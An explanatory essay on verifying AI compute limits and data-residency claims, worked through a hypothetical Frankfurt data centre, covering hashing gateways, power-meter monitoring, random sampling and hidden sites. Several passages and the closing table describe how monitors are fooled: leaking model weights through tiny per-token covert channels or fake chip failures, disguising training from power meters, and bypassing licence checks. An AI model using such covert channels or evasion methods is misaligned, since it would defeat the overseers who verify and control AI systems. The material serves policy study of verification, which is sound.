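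The design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can check what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that the verifier receives nothing but hashes, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has changed them.

This works only if all data leaving the building passes through the gateway. Someone has to watch the building for hidden cables and radio transmitters, and perhaps for signals sent through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others. They also do not limit secret messages coming in, since customers can write anything in a prompt.

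The gateway also can't stop an operator from doing secret work inside the data centre, though it makes it harder to get the results out. An operator could train a forbidden model and use it only inside the building, which would leave no hashes. Hashes that the operator couldn't explain with a declared model would appear only if someone outside used it. The verifier would still need compute accounting or sensors to notice the training.

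The answers themselves are the largest remaining leak. If the checking facility tolerates small differences between its result and the operator's, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. It is therefore very important to the design that the facility can repeat the operator's computation exactly.

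An operator could also leak data by pretending that a chip had failed and encoding a message in the point where an answer stops. Based on failure rates that Meta reported for its own training, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. That is too little to steal a model but enough to send a short message.

Storage looks affordable. For 100,000 chips, the operator would need at most about 1,260 petabytes of storage a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which is roughly €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is under 1% of the data centre's cost. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage figures assume that every token travels in its own message and gets its own hash, which is very wasteful.

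Hashing each message separately would also be unsafe if each held only one token. A model typically chooses each token from about 200,000 options, so if the rest of the message were predictable, the verifier could hash every possibility and read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a small software simulation that handled 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other devices already rewrite traffic at that speed, and stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades. The researchers expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, and they want security specialists to try to break it.

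## One data centre under both kinds of check

A hypothetical data centre near Frankfurt has 20,000 AI chips, ordinary servers that store customers' files, and one 100-gigabit-per-second link to the outside world. The provider claims that European customers' data never leaves the site and that nobody there carries out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the revoked American order. Both claims rule out an activity, but the two activities take very different amounts of time, money and electricity.

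### Months of computing, seconds of copying

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the forbidden run takes

10²⁶ / (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12,500,000 seconds,

or about 145 days with every chip in use. A customer database of one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the provider can send a copy over the link in

8 × 10¹² / 10¹¹ = 80 seconds.

In 145 days the link could carry about 156,000 such databases.

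The costs differ just as much. The run uses 69 million chip-hours, worth about $139 million at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for renting an Nvidia H100. They also cite a $90 price for a two-terabyte drive, which could hold two copies of the database.

The provider can hide the run only by giving a false account of what thousands of chips did for five months, such as by claiming that they were answering customers' questions, but it may be able to hide the copy by leaving one entry out of a log. The residency claim also has no threshold, so sending a single medical file abroad breaks the promise, whereas a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations is allowed.

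### What a meter can pick up

Sastry and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Over 145 days, it uses about 89 million kilowatt-hours. The power company has its own record of that use, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. Copying the database barely changes how much electricity the data centre uses, because the network equipment is already switched on.

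Chips that answer customers' questions also use a lot of power, so the power bill alone doesn't reveal the forbidden run, but the regular rhythm of the run's power use might. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter for the whole site needed only about two readings a second to detect that rhythm. The disguise that worked best against their program needed 93% more computation, which would stretch the forbidden run from 145 days to about 280 and leave months more in which it could be detected.

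Copying has no such rhythm. An encrypted copy on its way to a foreign office can look like a customer downloading its own files.

### Whether the total adds up

Compute accounting at a data centre would end with an argument that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Suppose the verifier has confirmed 90% of the Frankfurt site's computation over the 145 days. The other 10% amounts to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of what the forbidden run needs.

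The same argument fails for the link. Even if the verifier could account for 99.999% of the link's capacity over the same period, the remaining 0.001% could carry one and a half copies of the database.

But confirming 90% of the computation is hard. In separate tests on individual chips, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of a chip's maximum capacity from a power meter. If a provider could do this across the Frankfurt site, it could finish the forbidden run alongside its declared work in about 141 days. Under the strictest additional checks and assumptions, it could hide at most 5.9%, and the run would take 2.7 years. The hidden work that used the least power in the tests multiplied zeros, which doesn't train a model, so a real run would probably be harder to hide than the 41% suggests.

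If doubts remain, the verifier can demand that the provider switch the chips off, and then check that they stay off. A power meter is well suited to this check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats such a shutdown as the last resort that makes known data centres controllable. But switching off the storage servers would not affect data that had already been copied elsewhere.

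### 3,200 random checks

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for compute checks, included sampling. Chips would save snapshots of the model's weights, and inspectors would later examine some of the chips. The snapshots would have to be taken at random times, because a provider that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one.

While the forbidden run uses every chip, any single check will sample it. The provider could slow the run down and mix it with permitted work, but at 0.1% of the site's computation, the run would take almost 400 years. Even then, 3,200 random checks, about eight a year, would have a 96% chance of sampling it at least once.

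The copy occupies the link for 80 seconds in 145 days. If the verifier inspects the link at 3,200 random moments in that period, it has about a 2% chance of seeing the copy. It would need about 468,000 checks for a 95% chance. Sampling only the traffic that passed helps if the link is mostly idle. At 10% use, 3,200 samples would have about a 19% chance of including part of the copy. These figures hold only if the verifier recognises a violation when it sees one, which is doubtful for encrypted traffic.

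The advantage on the compute side may not last. Shavit warns that as chips get faster and training methods improve, inspectors need more samples to catch a run that produces an equally capable model. If better methods cut the required computation a hundredfold, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ operations to cover the same capability. The Frankfurt site could finish a run of that size in under a day and a half.

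### Why computing leaves a gap and copying doesn't

Economists call chip time a rival resource because one user's work takes time away from another's. If the provider uses 69 million chip-hours for the forbidden run, it can't sell those hours to customers, so it has to invent work to fill the gap in its accounts. But copying a database leaves the original intact, so customers can keep using their files and notice no difference. Sastry and colleagues contrast the limited capacity of chips with what earlier researchers called the "copy problem", which is that people can reproduce and share information at almost no cost.

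Baker and colleagues come close to comparing the two kinds of check. They list the resources that AI development uses and judge each by how specialised it is and how much physical space it takes. High-end chips rate highly on both, while training data takes little space and has many other uses. Electricity leaves a large trace, but everyone uses it. They conclude that verifiers can account for computation less intrusively than for the other resources.

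But their comparison concerns the inputs to AI, and no one seems to have compared checks on customers' data with checks on compute in similar detail. The closest practical link may be timing, since Alpay and Alpay offer their location test for rented cloud machines as a way to check where AI chips are.

The contrast also disappears once the forbidden run ends, because the finished model is itself data. Sastry and colleagues give finished models the same low rating for detectability as data. If the new model's weights take up a terabyte, they can be sent out of Frankfurt in 80 seconds, like the database. The verifier therefore has 145 days to catch the run, but very little time after it ends to stop the weights from spreading.

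Some ways of protecting data make compute checks harder. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes training in which each participant computes on its own data, so nobody has to gather the data in one place. This helps with residency, although the updates that participants exchange can still reveal something about the data. But if 20 sites shared the forbidden run equally, each would perform only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a verifier who looked at one site at a time would find nothing above the threshold.

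### Working institutions and hidden sites

A regulator can do much more today about the residency claim than about the training claim, even though this arithmetic makes the training claim look far easier to check. Audit firms already test cloud providers' controls, customers can enforce contracts, and Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million without having to read its internal logs. Most of the equivalent system for compute doesn't exist, and Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

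On-site inspection is an exception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers it usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits weren't yet feasible. Such audits would combine short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

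The institutions that oversee data residency still depend heavily on what companies disclose. Ider and Laurent, who built a tool for locating cloud machines, call checking the actual location of data "virtually impossible and never 100% reliable". A court can punish a company for a false claim about where data is kept only after someone has found the evidence.

The main objection to the compute check is that a provider could hide a data centre. The Frankfurt provider could let inspectors examine every chip at that site and train the forbidden model elsewhere. A secret site with 10,000 similar chips would need about 290 days to train it.

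Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can still find most sites of that size if nobody tries to conceal them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines that look out of place on a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like the equipment hospitals and supermarkets use. If the owner hides the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

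Counting chips only loosely limits how large a hidden site can be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those, or 10,000 chips, would be enough to fill the secret site.

Some researchers also doubt that the compute claim is worth so much effort. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a model of diminishing returns to argue that the advantage of very large AI systems will shrink, so limits on total computation may not stop powerful AI from spreading. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) rejects the idea that the models that use the most computation are the main source of risk. It argues that smaller models can perform as well as larger ones when developers combine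 them with good data, and that regulators should focus on data and models together. Regulators who followed that advice would have to track data and models, which people can copy in seconds.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computation will work indefinitely. They want verification to cover the newest and most capable systems, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before similar systems become common. The disagreement is partly about whether a few years' delay is worth the cost and intrusion.

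### Traffic records for residency

Residency checks could also use the hashing gateway, which would give the verifier a record of outgoing traffic that the provider couldn't rewrite later. The verifier can check a recorded AI answer by repeating the computation, but a database download gives it nothing to repeat. The provider would instead have to show who asked for the download, perhaps with a request that the customer had signed.

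Since random sampling would probably miss the copy, software would have to match every outgoing message to a legitimate request. This may be practical because equipment can count bytes exactly, while a power meter gives only a rough idea of how many operations chips performed. If every byte had to match a customer's request, an unexplained terabyte would stand out even among 156,000 others.

A provider could get around this by opening a sham customer account abroad and downloading the files through it. An employee could also carry a drive out in a pocket. Data can also leave the Frankfurt site in the answers its chips generate. At the leak rate Cankaya and colleagues estimate for answers the verifier can't reproduce exactly, 20,000 chips could send out the database in 23 days.

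The traffic record would create its own privacy problem, because the contents the provider must keep for later challenges would include the data that customers want to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to limit this for AI companies, such as keeping records for only a few days or letting large customers store their own. Keeping a random sample would save more storage but bring back the 2% problem.

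Residency auditors could borrow a simpler idea from Kimpson, who tested his monitoring program on training he knew it should flag. In one experiment, he used recordings of idle chips to set the alarm level but left them out of the examples of normal work. The program then raised no alarms on either the day's permitted work or the 188 periods of hidden training, so its output looked perfect. When he gave it known training, it flagged only 0.17%, which exposed the fault.

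A cloud auditor could do the same by having an engineer copy a harmless test file abroad and checking whether the provider's monitoring reports it. Without this test, a year with no reported incidents could mean either that no data moved or that the monitoring didn't work. The test is cheap and needs no new technology. It would mainly help with honest mistakes, since a provider determined to deceive could leave its monitoring on for the auditor's file and bypass it for its own copies.

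### Liability for compute reports

Compute reporting rules could place on providers the same burden of proof that TikTok failed to meet. The Frankfurt provider would have to show that its chips did the declared work, and a regulator could penalise it for an unexplained gap without finding the forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe a similar approach in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that a country is breaking the rules if it refuses to cooperate.

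If the provider expected to earn $2 billion from the model, had a 50% chance of being caught, and could keep the earnings even if caught, a fine would need to exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. TikTok's fine was far smaller. Holding executives personally liable for signing false declarations might deter them at lower cost, and would give engineers a reason to object before their managers signed.

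Blame is harder to assign when the provider rents its chips to someone else. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations by their customers, since the companies are likely to notice first. A failure to report would then count as evidence that the cloud company was involved.

These legal tools work poorly between rival states, because no court can make a major power pay a fine. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and abandoning the agreement as possible responses, but all of these also hurt the country that uses them. Residency has another advantage that would be hard to reproduce in compute reporting. A hospital that suspects its provider can complain, sue or switch providers, whereas a secret training run has no obvious customer whose contract has been broken.

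Chip tracing wouldn't work for checking where data is kept either. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible for advanced chips because a few companies dominate their production. Anyone can buy a storage drive, so a registry of drives would be hopeless.

The idea behind encryption carries over to chips a little better. If only the customer holds the key, a stolen copy of the data is useless. A regulator could similarly require chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Koopmanschap and Barten list such licences among existing proposals. A provider with physical access to the chips might still find a way to disable the licence check.

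### Where each check fails

The table gives an important weakness of each check for each kind of provider. Compute accounting has no row for data because copying uses almost no computation. Timed replies have no row for training because they show where chips are but not what the chips are doing.

| Check and claim | Provider that makes honest mistakes | Provider that cheats when it pays | Provider determined to deceive |
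|---|---|---|---|
| Audit report, data | A copy made outside the tested controls | Services left out of the audit | Forged records |
| Audit report, training | Chips missing from the inventory | Clusters left out of the audit | Forged records of jobs |
| Duty of proof, data | A copy the provider doesn't know about | A copy that saves more than the expected fine | Silence about the copy |
| Duty of proof, training | An error in the provider's own count | A model worth more than the expected fine | A state that no court can fine |
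| Timed replies, data | A misplaced backup that answers no messages | Spare copies on cheaper disks abroad | A secret second copy |
| Storage challenges, data | An extra copy in the wrong country | Promised backups moved abroad | A secret second copy |
| Re-running a sample, training | Rounding differences that look like false declarations | Work the provider never declared | Undeclared work, or false records built to pass |
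| Hardware attestation, data | Approved software that writes backups abroad | The same chip and software in a cheaper country | A signing key extracted from the chip |
| Hardware attestation, training | Older chips without the feature | Chips kept out of the scheme | A signing key extracted from the chip |
| Proofs about logs, data | Copies that nobody logged | Entries left out | False destinations |
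| Proofs about logs, training | Jobs that nobody logged | Jobs left out, unless the chip-hours fail to add up | False descriptions of jobs |
| Customer-held keys, data | Files the service has to decrypt | Files the service has to decrypt | Text copied while decrypted |
| Compute accounting, training | Slow software that looks like hidden work | Work within the margin of error | A hidden data centre |
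| Hashing gateway, data | A misdirected backup that the sample misses | Downloads by a sham customer | A drive carried out of the building |
| Hashing gateway, training | Honest answers that the verifier can't reproduce exactly | A model used only inside the site | Weights leaked slowly through ordinary answers |
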